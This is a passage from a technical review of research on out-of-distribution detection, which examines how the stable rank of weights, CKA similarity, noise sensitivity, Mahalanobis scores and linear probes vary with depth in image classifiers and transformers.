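A layer can preserve detail that lies in the null space of its patch matrix, because patches overlap and detail missing from one output position can still reach another. For example, suppose a kernel copies the centre of each patch and ignores the other eight positions. Its patch matrix maps 512 of the 576 directions to zero, yet the layer reproduces its input exactly, because every position is at the centre of some patch. The patch matrix also leaves out batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately and can change which directions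 are strong.

### The drop in stable rank

In the early layers, the stable rank of the weights grows roughly exponentially with depth. Much of this growth comes from the design of the networks, since the standard VGG and ResNet designs double the number of channels several times between the first layers and the last. For a 3-by-3 kernel with $H$ channels in and out, a matrix of independent, normally distributed random weights has a stable rank of about $9H/16$, which is 36 for 64 channels and 288 for 512, so an untrained network would show a similar rise.

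At the transition layer, the stable rank suddenly falls to a small value. Random weights in a layer with 512 channels would have kept it near 288, so the fall must come from training. Pooling layers shrink the grid by merging neighbouring positions. The transition layer usually comes just after the last pooling layer, not counting the final step that averages over the whole grid, but in ResNet-18 it comes slightly later.

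Uematsu and colleagues located the transition layer by eye and marked its depth on the plots of their other measures. They report changes near that depth in all of those measures, including the scores for telling OOD images from ID ones. But they also describe individual results across the architectures as possibly "rather noisy", and it is easy to see a change in a noisy curve at a depth that is already marked. Using a rule to locate the change in each measure separately would have been a stronger test of whether the changes coincide.

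The shrinking grid may also contribute to the drop. After four halvings, a 32-by-32 image becomes a 2-by-2 grid. More than half of a 3-by-3 kernel then covers padding, the zeros that such networks usually add around the edge, and each corner weight is applied to real data at only one position in four. Weight decay shrinks weights that receive little gradient from the training data, which could lower the stable rank regardless of the categories.

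The stable rank of the features falls at almost the same depth. To measure it, Uematsu and colleagues average each channel over the grid, so that a layer with 64 channels gives 64 numbers per image. They then compute how the training images of each category vary around that category's mean, and average over the $K$ categories:

$$\bar\Sigma = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c}(x_{i,c}-\mu_c)(x_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top.$$

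Here $x_{i,c}$ holds the features of image $i$ in category $c$, $\mu_c$ is the category's mean, and $N_c$ is the number of images in it. The covariance matrix $\bar\Sigma$ describes how strongly the features vary in each direction.

Averaging over the grid discards positions in the image, and subtracting $\mu_c$ removes the differences between categories. The drop therefore means that the averaged features within one category come to vary mainly along a few directions. The calculation uses only CIFAR-10 training images, so the drop does not directly describe OOD features.

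The stable rank of a covariance matrix also gives less weight to low-variance directions than the stable rank of the features does, because it squares the variances. If one direction has a variance of 1 and 99 others have a variance of 0.1 each, the stable rank is 1.99 for the covariance matrix and 10.9 for the matrix of centred features. The layer at which stable rank drops can be compared between weights and features, but the values cannot.

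A separate measurement also found that networks of this kind end with low-dimensional features. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained eleven networks on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes and computed the participation ratio of their final features:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal directions of the features. The ratio equals the number of directions if the variance is spread evenly. It was 3.0 for VGG-13, 4.1 for ResNet-18 and 3.8 for ResNet-34, and this calculation included the differences between categories. Across the eleven networks, those with higher ratios tended to be more accurate. Good performance on familiar images thus goes with few dimensions, but not with as few as possible.

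### Similarity between layers

Uematsu and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare how two layers arrange the same inputs. Despite its name, it does not measure the alignment of features with weights. For each layer, they took the features of 10,000 inputs from one dataset, subtracted the mean, and recorded the inner product of every pair of inputs in a matrix $K$. For layers 1 and 2,

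$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_1^\top K_2)}{\|K_1\|_F\,\|K_2\|_F}.$$

CKA is 1 if the two layers arrange the inputs identically apart from rotation and overall scale. It is near 0 if pairs of inputs that are similar at one layer are no more likely than average to be similar at the other.

CKA between layers beyond the transition layer is high for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, so these later layers rearrange the inputs very little. CKA falls across the transition, more abruptly for CIFAR-100 images. Uematsu and colleagues conclude that the transition discards most of the information particular to OOD inputs but keeps much of that in ID inputs.

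But CKA can fall even when a layer loses no information. The earlier example layer, which multiplies three coordinates by 10, 5 and 0.05, is invertible. Four unfamiliar inputs that vary by ±0.1 on the first axis and ±3.6 on the third, in every combination, give a CKA of only 0.03 between the layer's input and output. This is because the third axis dominates the differences before the layer and the first axis dominates them afterward. Four familiar inputs that vary by ±1 on each of the first two axes give 0.86. These results match the reported contrast between OOD and ID images.

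CKA is sensitive to changes in the relative strength of directions, but not to shrinkage that affects all the differences between inputs equally. If the unfamiliar inputs differed only on the third axis, CKA would be exactly 1, even though the layer makes their differences twenty times smaller.

One of the paper's results also fits poorly with the idea that the network simply loses information about unfamiliar inputs. When Uematsu and colleagues compared each layer with the penultimate layer, CKA for layers well before the transition was higher for SVHN and MNIST than for CIFAR-10. By this measure, the late features preserve more of the early arrangement of digits than of familiar photographs. The researchers suggest that the early layers gradually reshape familiar images but leave far-OOD images mostly unchanged until the transition. That is plausible, but it means that CKA shows an unusually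 sharp change for OOD images rather than an unusually large one overall.

CKA cannot detect dataset bias, because centring removes each dataset's mean. The matrices from which Uematsu and colleagues compute CKA between deep layers have a lower stable rank for CIFAR-100 images than for CIFAR-10 images. They suggest that this is because out-of-distribution (OOD) features reflect only the bias of the dataset. But with the mean removed, the lower rank must instead reflect that CIFAR-100 images differ from each other along fewer directions than CIFAR-10 images do. This fits the claim that OOD detail is lost, but it does not show that dataset bias replaces it.

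### Noise from one layer to another

The stable rank describes one layer at a time. To follow a signal through several layers, Uematsu and colleagues added random noise to the features at one layer and measured the relative change at a later one:

$$\psi = \frac{\|M(x+\eta\|x\|)-M(x)\|^2}{\|M(x)\|^2}.$$

Here $x$ is the feature vector at the first layer, $M$ is the part of the network between the two layers, and $\eta$ is a random vector of length 0.1, a tenth the length of the features. The median of the noise sensitivity $\psi$ was taken over each dataset.

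When both layers lay on the same side of the transition, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 features were similarly sensitive to noise. When the noise entered before the transition and the measurement came after it, the CIFAR-100 features changed much more than the CIFAR-10 features. The paper attributes this to low-dimensional weights that filter noise out of ID features but not out of OOD features.

The example layer suggests instead that, for a single linear layer, greater noise sensitivity is just another sign of poor alignment. Noise a tenth as long as the input gives an average sensitivity of 0.005 for the familiar input (3, 2, 0) and 0.60 for the unfamiliar input (0.3, 0, 3.6). The noise is almost equally large in both outputs, but the familiar input's output is ten times as long, so the noise changes it proportionally less. Measuring sensitivity across several layers adds more information, because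 it includes the activation functions, batch normalisation and residual connections that the analysis of weight matrices leaves out.

High sensitivity to noise also limits how strong dataset bias can be. The denominator of $\psi$ is the squared length of the whole feature vector, including the part the dataset's images share. If that part were very long, noise would change the features only slightly relative to their length. Dataset bias may still be most of what remains of an OOD image, but it must be weak enough for modest noise to disturb it. The result shows that OOD features are fragile, but because the network does not normally add such noise, it does not show that their detail has become unreadable.

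### Length and alignment as the shift grows

CIFAR-100, SVHN and MNIST differ from CIFAR-10 in many ways at once. Kang and colleagues instead made gradual changes to images of the kind each network was trained on, rotating MNIST digits for a four-layer network and adding noise to CIFAR-10 images for a ResNet-20. At several layers, they computed the average squared length of the features after multiplication by the weight matrix and divided it by the value for training-distribution images. In the later layers, this ratio fell as the rotation or noise increased, and it fell more at greater depth.

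At one chosen layer of each network, they also measured alignment as the share of squared length in the strong directions:

$$\frac{\|V_{\text{top}}^\top \phi\|^2}{\|\phi\|^2},$$

where $\phi$ is the feature vector entering the layer and the columns of $V_{\text{top}}$ are the top singular directions of the layer's weight matrix. Because of the squaring, the unfamiliar inputs in the example would score 0.007 here, instead of the earlier 0.08. Alignment also fell as the shift grew.

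This experiment is better evidence on the second step of the account than a comparison between datasets, because it uses the same images throughout and varies only how much they are altered. But it tests familiar categories in an unfamiliar form, whereas Uematsu and colleagues tested new categories. It also measures alignment at only one layer per network, so it cannot show whether alignment falls abruptly at some depth.

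The same trends appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet categories and tested on sketches and artistic renditions of them. This network may have had no clear transition layer, since Uematsu and colleagues saw one only in networks trained on few categories. If so, OOD features can become shorter and less aligned without such a layer. Kang and colleagues did not measure the stable rank of the ResNet-50's weights, so their results don't show whether it had one.

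The length of a feature vector is also an imperfect measure of how much detail it retains. Halving every vector loses no information because it can be reversed, and dataset bias can lengthen a vector without helping to distinguish two images from the same dataset. The adversarial digits and noisy photographs of faces described earlier had longer features than the originals, so unfamiliar inputs do not always produce shorter features.

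### Is low rank the cause?

All these measurements are correlations between quantities at a given depth. To show that low-dimensional weights cause the changes in OOD features, an experiment would have to vary the rank while keeping everything else the same.

The closest test that Uematsu and colleagues ran was to change the training data. Networks trained on SVHN or MNIST, which have ten categories like CIFAR-10, showed a similar transition. Networks trained on CIFAR-100 did not compress their weights in the same way. According to the paper, the stable rank "does not reach 100", the value expected from the number of categories. The CKA comparison showed no visible block of similar late layers, and noise sensitivity was comparatively high. The architectures were the same, so a shrinking grid cannot fully explain the transition in the CIFAR-10 networks.

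But besides having more categories than CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per category instead of 5,000, and its categories are harder to tell apart. Any of these differences could change the features directly as well as through the rank of the weights. A cleaner test would be to train several networks on the same images, vary the rank of their weights through batch size, learning rate and weight decay, and compare their OOD features. Galanti and colleagues varied rank this way and found that it was only slightly linked to accuracy.

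Removing weak directions from a trained network tests only whether its accuracy depends on them. Uematsu and colleagues deleted singular values below a chosen fraction of the largest one, and the network kept its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about half its parameters removed. Yadav kept only the principal directions that held 95% of the variance in the features of three networks, and accuracy fell by an average of 0.03 percentage points. The networks evidently do not need the weak directions to classify ID images. Neither paper reports whether the labels given to OOD images stayed the same, which would show directly whether the classifier uses the OOD detail that remains in those directions.

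Idnani and colleagues found null-space failures on new domains in networks trained on several collections, including rotated digits, wildlife photographs and pictures in different artistic styles. Projecting the intermediate features onto the span of the directions that gave the highest training accuracy consistently improved performance on the new domains.

The null space here consists of the feature directions in which training images do not vary. It is not the null space of the weights, and a later weight matrix may still pass on components in these directions. If the matrix had mapped them to zero, deleting them first would have changed nothing. So if the later layers stayed fixed, the improvement means that some unfamiliar components were getting through and harming the predictions. In those networks, interference from these components would add to any loss of useful detail.

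### Transformers and language models

Most layer-by-layer comparisons of the rank, length or alignment of familiar and unfamiliar features still come from small convolutional image classifiers. Current language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (such as pieces of words) and pass a vector for each token, called its hidden state, through many layers with residual connections. Kang and colleagues included a transformer trained on Amazon reviews in their study but examined only its outputs. Research from 2026 measures some related quantities inside transformers, with mixed results.

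In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) found that unfamiliar inputs can spread hidden states further apart. They trained a twelve-layer transformer to infer a line $f(x) = ax + b$ from example points, with $a$ and $b$ between −1 and 1. When they tested it on coefficients between 1 and 2, the last token's hidden state was further from those of the earlier tokens than it was for familiar lines, and this difference grew through the intermediate layers. When they swapped the training and test ranges, the unfamiliar lines gave smaller distances than the familiar ones, so the direction of the change seems to depend on the size of the numbers rather than on unfamiliarity itself.

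These are distances between tokens in one prompt, so they do not measure how well the network separates different unfamiliar inputs. Sharma and colleagues also fitted linear approximations to individual layers and found that some layers strongly amplified far-OOD inputs along a few directions. Low-rank layers can do this if an unfamiliar input overlaps with a strong direction. This amplification is a counterexample to the idea that unfamiliar inputs mostly fall in the weak directions and shrink.

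Removing layers gave some evidence that the distortion matters. Sharma and colleagues took a version of the language model Llama 3.1 8B trained further on mathematics and searched for layers whose removal improved its accuracy on questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. Accuracy rose from 36.7% to 44.1%, and the distances between hidden states moved closer to those for familiar mathematics problems. No removal improved accuracy on the familiar problems. However, the search used validation data from the unfamiliar task, so the choice of layers was partly fitted to that task.

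In another set of language models, harder inputs gave more concentrated hidden states. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the final hidden state's squared length came from its largest 5% or 10% of entries. In Qwen2.5 models, this share rose with harder mathematics problems, more answer options, longer texts, and passages that contradicted what the model had learnt. As texts grew from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the concentration hardly changed in the intermediate layers and differed only in the last ones.

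Hard or long questions can still be familiar to a model, so Jin and colleagues ran a clearer test by training transformers from scratch on artificial facts generated by logical rules. In the largest network, with 1.34 billion parameters, the top 5% of entries in the hidden state held 29.60% of its squared length for memorised facts after 2,500 training steps. The figure was 29.75% for new facts that followed from familiar combinations of rules and 30.11% for facts from unfamiliar combinations. The smaller networks showed no clear trend. The difference of half a percentage point is small compared with the near-total loss of OOD detail that Uematsu and colleagues describe. The measure also depends on the choice of axes, so rotating every hidden state could change it without affecting the rank or the information.

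It is also unclear whether transformers have a transition layer. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) estimates the number of directions in which small changes to a hidden state affect a language model's prediction. This number rises gradually with depth but stays far below the size of the hidden state. By contrast, *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, in a network trained on genetic sequences, the effective rank of the features rises until layers 9 and 10 and then drops at layer 11. Repeated runs also disagree much more from that depth on. Neither measurement compares familiar with unfamiliar inputs. *GRADE* (2026) makes a related comparison between questions that Llama-3-8B can and cannot answer. Its rank-based measure differs only marginally between the two groups at every layer, and no single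 layer stands out.

The stable rank is also harder to interpret in language models, because a few entries of their hidden states vary far more than the rest. In the models examined in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the most variable entry accounts for about 9% of the total variance on average, and for up to 17% in some models. The stable rank of the centred hidden states can't exceed the total variance divided by that entry's variance. This limit is about 11 when the entry's share is 9%, and about 6 when it is 17%, even if the remaining variance is spread evenly over thousands of directions. A low stable rank in such a model could therefore reflect one unusual entry rather than a general loss of dimensions.

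## How well unfamiliar inputs can be told apart at each depth

In Uematsu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, even near-OOD images can be reliably detected in the deep layers, where they say most of the images' detail is suppressed. As the three-coordinate example showed, OOD inputs can lose this detail and still be detectable if they cluster in a region that contains no ID inputs.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) includes a two-dimensional map of the penultimate-layer features of a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 test images form ten small clusters, one per category, and the Tiny ImageNet images form one large separate cluster. Such maps distort distances, so this one illustrates the separation but does not measure it. Despite the separation on the map, the paper concludes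 that late layers are poor for detecting out-of-distribution inputs and that a much earlier layer works better.

### The Mahalanobis distance

Uematsu and colleagues measure how far a feature vector lies from the training data with the Mahalanobis distance. At a given layer it is

$$M(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(x-\mu_c)^\top\, \bar\Sigma^{-1}\, (x-\mu_c)},$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean of category $c$ and $\bar\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features within categories, described earlier. A large distance marks the input as OOD. If $v_k$ are the principal directions of $\bar\Sigma$ and $\lambda_k$ the variances along them, the squared distance to one category's mean is

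$$\sum_k \frac{\left(v_k^\top (x-\mu_c)\right)^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

Each deviation is therefore measured in units of the training images' standard deviation in that direction. A deviation of 0.1 where the standard deviation is 0.01 counts as much as a deviation of 10 where it is 1. When ID features vary along few directions, even a small OOD component in another direction is easy to detect.

Shrinking alone therefore cannot change the distance. The earlier example layer multiplies three coordinates by 10, 5 and 0.05. Suppose the familiar inputs centre on (3, 2, 0) with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.1. The unfamiliar input (0.3, 0, 3.6) then has a Mahalanobis distance of 36.2, almost all of it from the third coordinate. The layer makes both the third coordinate and the familiar inputs' spread along it twenty times smaller, and the distance is still 36.2.

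In practice, Uematsu and colleagues ignore directions whose variance is less than about a millionth of the largest, to avoid dividing by values close to zero. In the example, this removes the third axis after the layer but not before it, and the distance drops to 3.4. This is still large enough to detect the input, because only about 0.4% of familiar inputs would lie that far out if they were normally distributed. The other unfamiliar input, (0.3, 0, −3.6), now has the same two remaining coordinates and therefore the same distance, so the score can distinguish both from the familiar inputs but not from each other.

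Real OOD features seem to keep more than this. Uematsu and colleagues detected OOD inputs best when they used roughly 200 to 400 directions at the penultimate layer, which has 512 features. That is far more directions than the ten categories would need, so some of the signal must lie in directions along which ID features hardly vary.

The paper suggests that this signal is dataset bias and places it in the null space of the following weight matrices. But its account also requires the bias to influence the label, which is possible only if part of the bias lies in strong directions.

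### Detection after the transition layer

In the early layers of the CIFAR-10 networks, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance varies greatly with the layer and the OOD dataset. After the transition layer, it settles at high values for all three datasets, and the change is clearest for CIFAR-100. At the penultimate layer of VGG-13, the median AUROC was 0.898 for CIFAR-100, 0.948 for SVHN and 0.936 for MNIST. The corresponding medians for ResNet-18 were 0.919, 0.958 and 0.956.

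For far-OOD images, the distance worked extremely well at some early layers. A drop in rank is evidently not necessary for detecting digits, which differ from photographs of animals in colour and texture. CIFAR-100 images resemble CIFAR-10 images in colour and texture and differ mainly in what they show. Deep layers should detect them better because a classifier represents categories there, whether or not the weights lose dimensions abruptly.

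Adding early layers to the score made near-OOD detection worse. When Uematsu and colleagues used an established method to combine the distances from several layers, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 was about 0.86, compared with about 0.90 for the penultimate layer alone. The combination did improve detection of easier OOD images.

A second score tests the role of the weights more directly. It is the length of the feature vector's projection onto the singular directions of a layer's weight matrix whose singular values are at least about 1% of the largest. A short projection marks the input as OOD. Before the example layer, the projection's length is 3.6 for the familiar input (3, 2, 0) and 0.3 for the unfamiliar inputs.

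The AUROC of this score also varies widely with layer and dataset, but it is high around the transition layer for every dataset and architecture, although it does not always peak there. Uematsu and colleagues take this as evidence that the weights remove null-space components at this depth. However, the projected length is the product of alignment and the length of the whole feature vector, so a short vector gets an OOD-like score even if it is perfectly aligned. The AUROC curve alone therefore cannot distinguish a change in alignment from a change in vector length.

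Noise sensitivity showed a similar pattern. It detected CIFAR-100 images well only when noise was added before the transition layer and sensitivity was measured after it, with the AUROC reaching about 0.90. This makes it less likely that the pattern is an artifact of the Mahalanobis distance, although all the scores come from the same networks and the same three OOD datasets.

### Networks trained on other datasets

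The pattern does not hold in networks trained on CIFAR-100, where the stable rank of the weights drops too little. With CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance tends to rise with depth but never levels off. For the other OOD datasets, the AUROC varies greatly between layers throughout the network. Uematsu and colleagues conclude that a hundred categories would require a much deeper and wider network.

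Their account predicts this, but the geometry of the categories could also explain it. The Mahalanobis distance is measured to the nearest category mean. A hundred means leave less empty space than ten, so an OOD input is more likely to land near one of them even if the weights are equally low-dimensional. Testing a network large enough to compress CIFAR-100 would help separate the two explanations, but the paper does not do this.

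Networks trained on SVHN or MNIST show the plateau after the transition layer, but their AUROC is higher at other layers, so detection is not necessarily most accurate where it is stable. These experiments also included no near-OOD dataset, the kind for which the transition seemed to matter most.

### Detection from an early layer

Abdelzad and colleagues tested each layer to find the best one for detecting unfamiliar inputs. At each layer, they averaged the absolute values in every channel and trained a one-class support vector machine on the resulting features of the training images. This classifier draws a boundary around one group of examples and needs no counterexamples. They then measured detection errors with an out-of-distribution dataset and chose the layer with the fewest errors.

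In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the second convolutional layer was best at distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Its AUROC was 0.959 for Tiny ImageNet and 0.973 for SVHN, compared with 0.909 and 0.916 for a Mahalanobis distance computed near the output. In a ResNet-44, also trained on CIFAR-10, the gap for Tiny ImageNet was much wider, at 0.983 against 0.738.

Their explanation is that late layers learn to separate the categories, which splits the in-distribution data into several clusters, while an earlier layer keeps the data in a single cluster that is easier to draw a boundary around. The choice of out-of-distribution dataset seems to have mattered little, since the same ResNet layer gave the fewest errors with Tiny ImageNet, two sets of scene photographs and SVHN.

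The best layer of the ResNet-44 was its thirteenth residual layer. The network has 21 residual blocks, so if each block counts as a layer, the thirteenth is past the middle. The paper's description of the best layers as always low-level fits the VGG better than the ResNet.

### Does the best depth depend on the image?

Lin, Dutta Roy and Li (2021), in *MOOD*, propose that simple OOD images are best detected early and complex ones late. They used a network with five exits, each with its own trained classifier, and scored images at each exit by their energy,

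$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{o_j},$$

where $o_j$ are the category scores at that exit. High energy means that no category scores well and marks the input as OOD. As a measure of complexity, they took the size of the image file after lossless compression in the PNG format. Their system sends images with small files to early exits, which also saves computation.

The table shows how detection changes with depth when exits are fixed. It lists the OOD datasets from simplest to most complex, with the AUROC at the first exit and at the best one. For comparison, CIFAR-10 images average 2,271 bytes and CIFAR-100 images 2,247.

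| OOD dataset | Average file size (bytes) | CIFAR-10 network: first exit | CIFAR-10 network: best exit | CIFAR-100 network: first exit | CIFAR-100 network: best exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 456 | 0.974 | 0.990 (exit 5) | 0.906 | 0.959 (exit 3) |
| K-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 799 | 0.980 | 0.987 (exit 4) | 0.865 | 0.956 (exit 4) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 917 | 0.987 | 0.993 (exit 4) | 0.971 | 0.983 (exit 4) |
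| LSUN scenes, cropped | 1,498 | 0.980 | 0.988 (exit 3) | 0.944 | 0.961 (exit 2) |
| SVHN | 1,736 | 0.865 | 0.950 (exit 4) | 0.742 | 0.836 (exit 3) |
| Textures | 2,165 | 0.806 | 0.873 (exit 3) | 0.600 | 0.727 (exit 5) |
| STL10 (objects) | 2,222 | 0.656 | 0.676 (exit 3) | 0.719 | 0.774 (exit 5) |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,255 | 0.892 | 0.913 (exit 3) | 0.719 | 0.766 (exit 4) |
| iSUN (scenes) | 2,690 | 0.928 | 0.961 (exit 2) | 0.611 | 0.807 (exit 4) |
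| LSUN scenes, resized | 2,695 | 0.941 | 0.961 (exit 2) | 0.692 | 0.809 (exit 3) |

These figures do not support the proposed rule. In the CIFAR-10 network the trend is reversed, with the simplest digits detected best at the last exit and the most complex scenes at the second. The CIFAR-100 network shows no clear trend. Lin and colleagues cite Fashion-MNIST as a case for early exits and iSUN as a case for late ones, but exit 4 is best for both. Stopping earlier makes detection slightly worse for Fashion-MNIST and much worse for iSUN. An early exit is therefore often good enough for simple images, but no better than a later one.

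The adaptive system sometimes outperforms every fixed exit, as on MNIST with the CIFAR-10 network, where its AUROC is 0.998. We can infer little about early features from this, because the system chooses each image's exit by file size and then compares images scored at different exits. Averaged over the ten datasets, always using the CIFAR-10 network's third exit gives a higher AUROC (0.925) than the adaptive system (0.913).

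Uematsu and colleagues suggest a variant in which the best depth depends on how much the OOD images differ in complexity from the training images. They argue that images of very different complexity lose their detail sooner, so dataset bias dominates their features at an earlier layer. The CIFAR-10 results of Lin and colleagues do not fit this either. MNIST differs most from CIFAR-10 in file size but is detected best at exit 5, while Places365 differs by only 16 bytes and is detected best at exit 3. For the easy datasets, however, the exits differ little in score. MNIST already reaches 0.988 at the second exit, so it matters little which exit scores highest.

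### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of OOD images. Early layers respond to colour and texture, which is enough to tell most of the OOD datasets in the early-layer studies apart from the training data. Uematsu and colleagues found the clearest benefit from depth when a network trained on CIFAR-10 was given CIFAR-100 images, a case that the main results of Abdelzad and colleagues do not include.

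Tiny ImageNet seems to be a counterexample, since it counts as near-OOD and an early layer still detected it well, but that layer may have detected how the researchers prepared the pictures as much as what the pictures show. Abdelzad and colleagues shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, which changes fine texture. The two versions of LSUN in the table show how much such preparation can matter. Both come from the same collection of scenes, yet the resized files are almost twice as large as the cropped ones, and the best AUROC in the CIFAR-100 network is 0.809 for the resized version and 0.961 for the cropped one. Testing cropped pictures at the same early layer would settle whether preparation affected the Tiny ImageNet result.

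How well unfamiliar inputs can be told apart also depends on the score. The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each category forms an ellipsoid of the same shape, which describes early features poorly if the categories still overlap in irregular ways. A one-class support vector machine can follow a more irregular boundary. The Mahalanobis distance is also sensitive to the length of the feature vectors, and *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that dividing each vector by its length first consistently improves detection. In the CIFAR-10 network of Lin and colleagues, the average AUROC at the last exit was 0.905 with the energy score and 0.828 with the Mahalanobis distance. That gap is about three times as large as the gap between the best and worst exits with the energy score.

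Neither explanation accounts for the poor results near the output of the ResNet-44. Its Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of only 0.738 for Tiny ImageNet, while the ResNet-18 of Uematsu and colleagues reached 0.919 for CIFAR-100. Both networks were trained on CIFAR-10, both results came from late layers, and both OOD datasets are near-OOD. The ResNet-44 is much narrower, and the two groups trained their networks and computed the distance somewhat differently, but neither paper tests whether these differences matter. Finding the cause would require applying both scores at every layer of the same networks.

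### Pretrained vision transformers

Large pretrained networks have mostly replaced small classifiers in this kind of research. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared layers in seven families of these networks, mostly vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. The main one was CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its features with those of a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a dog". A picture that matches none of the phrases well counts as OOD.

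Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that, with ImageNet as the ID dataset and natural species, scenes and textures as OOD data, the last layer was usually the best single layer. A few intermediate layers did better in particular networks, but not consistently. This agrees with the depth curves of Uematsu and colleagues more than with an early optimum. However, the test put early layers at a disadvantage because it passed every layer's features through the network's own final stage, which training had fitted only to the last layer. An early layer with poor detection may therefore still contain signal that this stage cannot use.

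Combining layers improved OOD detection in CLIP. The method averages the scores of up to five layers, always including the last, and chooses the combination without any OOD data. In ViT-B/16, a medium-sized version of CLIP, the average AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.935. On two near-OOD datasets it rose from 0.681 to 0.757, so earlier layers helped with near-OOD images here, unlike in the CIFAR-10 networks. The benefit almost vanished in a larger CLIP model and was minimal in vision transformers trained on labelled categories, the models most like ordinary classifiers. Even in ViT-B/16, detection got worse for one of the scene datasets.

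De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026) argue in *Not All Layers Are Equal* that no fixed combination of layers suits every image. They used the true ID and OOD labels to find which layers helped most for each image. In ViT-B/16, these were often early and middle layers, especially for textures. In ViT-B/32, which divides the image into larger patches, they were mostly late layers.

They then trained a small network to choose the layers for each picture. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID pictures, 18.9% of OOD pictures passed as familiar, compared with 30.7% for the fixed combination. Much of this improvement came from training with web photographs as stand-ins for OOD data. When the training used only material made from ID pictures, about 27% of OOD pictures passed. Every combination also had to include the last layer, so the experiment did not test whether earlier layers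 would be enough without it.

*TrustMix* (2026) finds a similar benefit with the Mahalanobis distance. In deeper architectures, the distance averaged over several blocks was a better signal of out-of-distribution inputs than the distance at the last layer alone.

The last layer can be useful for detecting unfamiliar pictures even when it is poor for identifying what they show. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes trained to recognise new categories are less accurate in the deeper layers of pretrained vision transformers, mainly when the new pictures differ from the pretraining pictures.

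## Decoding experiments: is the information gone or only hard to read?

Odonnat and colleagues found that probes for new categories can become less accurate in deeper layers of pretrained vision transformers. This is more direct evidence of information loss than detection scores, because a probe tests whether the features still distinguish unfamiliar pictures from each other. But probe accuracy can fall either because later layers destroy this information or because they only make it harder to read.

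### What a linear probe can show

For OOD pictures, a linear probe learns to predict the pictures' own categories. For example, a probe on a CIFAR-10 network might learn to tell apples from clocks. If the probe does better than chance on pictures it wasn't trained on, the features contain information about the category.

A probe's failure proves much less than its success, because the features may still contain the information. Suppose a layer places four groups of pictures at the corners of a square, with each category at two opposite corners. The features determine the category exactly, but a linear probe, which separates the categories with a straight line, gets at most three corners right. A probe can also fail because it has too few training examples. CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, has about 30 training pictures per species, and a linear probe on 512 features must fit 512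 weights for each species.

Faint information is also hard to decode because most researchers train probes by some form of gradient descent, which learns slowly along directions in which the features vary little. With squared error, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the probe's error along a principal direction by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the features in that direction and $\eta$ is proportional to the learning rate. If the error halves at every step along a direction with variance 1, it takes about 1,400 steps to halve along a direction with variance 0.001. A probe trained for too few steps will therefore miss information that is still in the features.

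A probe's success is also limited evidence. A label with ten equally likely values carries only 3.3 bits, so a probe could predict it perfectly from a layer that has lost everything else about the picture. Uematsu and colleagues could therefore be right that most of the information disappears, even where a probe for categories succeeds.

In a plain chain of layers, later features depend only on earlier ones, so if a probe does better at a later layer, the earlier layer must have contained information that its own probe missed.

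### The extractor and the tunnel

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) attached probes to the layers of fully connected, VGG and residual networks trained on small images. Probe accuracy on the training categories rises through the early layers and then levels off. The paper calls the early layers the extractor and the rest the tunnel, which starts at the layer where the probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, this is layer 7 of 19, so more than half the layers add very little accuracy. In a ResNet-34, it is layer 20 for CIFAR-10 and layer 29 for CIFAR-100.

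The features lose dimensions in the tunnel. Masarczyk and colleagues measured this by numerical rank, the number of singular values of the features' covariance matrix that exceed a thousandth of the largest. The rank falls to about ten, the number of categories in CIFAR-10, in the fully connected and VGG networks, but stays higher in the residual networks.

New probes were then trained on the frozen CIFAR-10 networks, using pictures from ten CIFAR-100 categories. In most of the networks, probe accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell along with the numerical rank. Several other OOD datasets gave the same pattern, and in VGG-19 the decline started around layer 7 each time.

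STL-10 was the least affected dataset. Its photographs come from a different source than CIFAR-10's, but the two datasets share nine of their ten categories. The tunnel therefore seems to preserve the distinctions the network learned to make, even in photographs from another source, and to weaken others.

Networks trained on fewer CIFAR-100 categories also had longer tunnels, and their probes for CIFAR-10 pictures began to lose accuracy at earlier layers. This fits Uematsu and colleagues' finding that networks trained on all of CIFAR-100 have no clear transition layer. However, the tunnel is not the same as the layers after the transition. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the tunnel starts at layer 7, several layers before the transition layer, which usually comes after the last pooling layer. Probes may therefore start to lose accuracy on unfamiliar categories before the stable rank drops.

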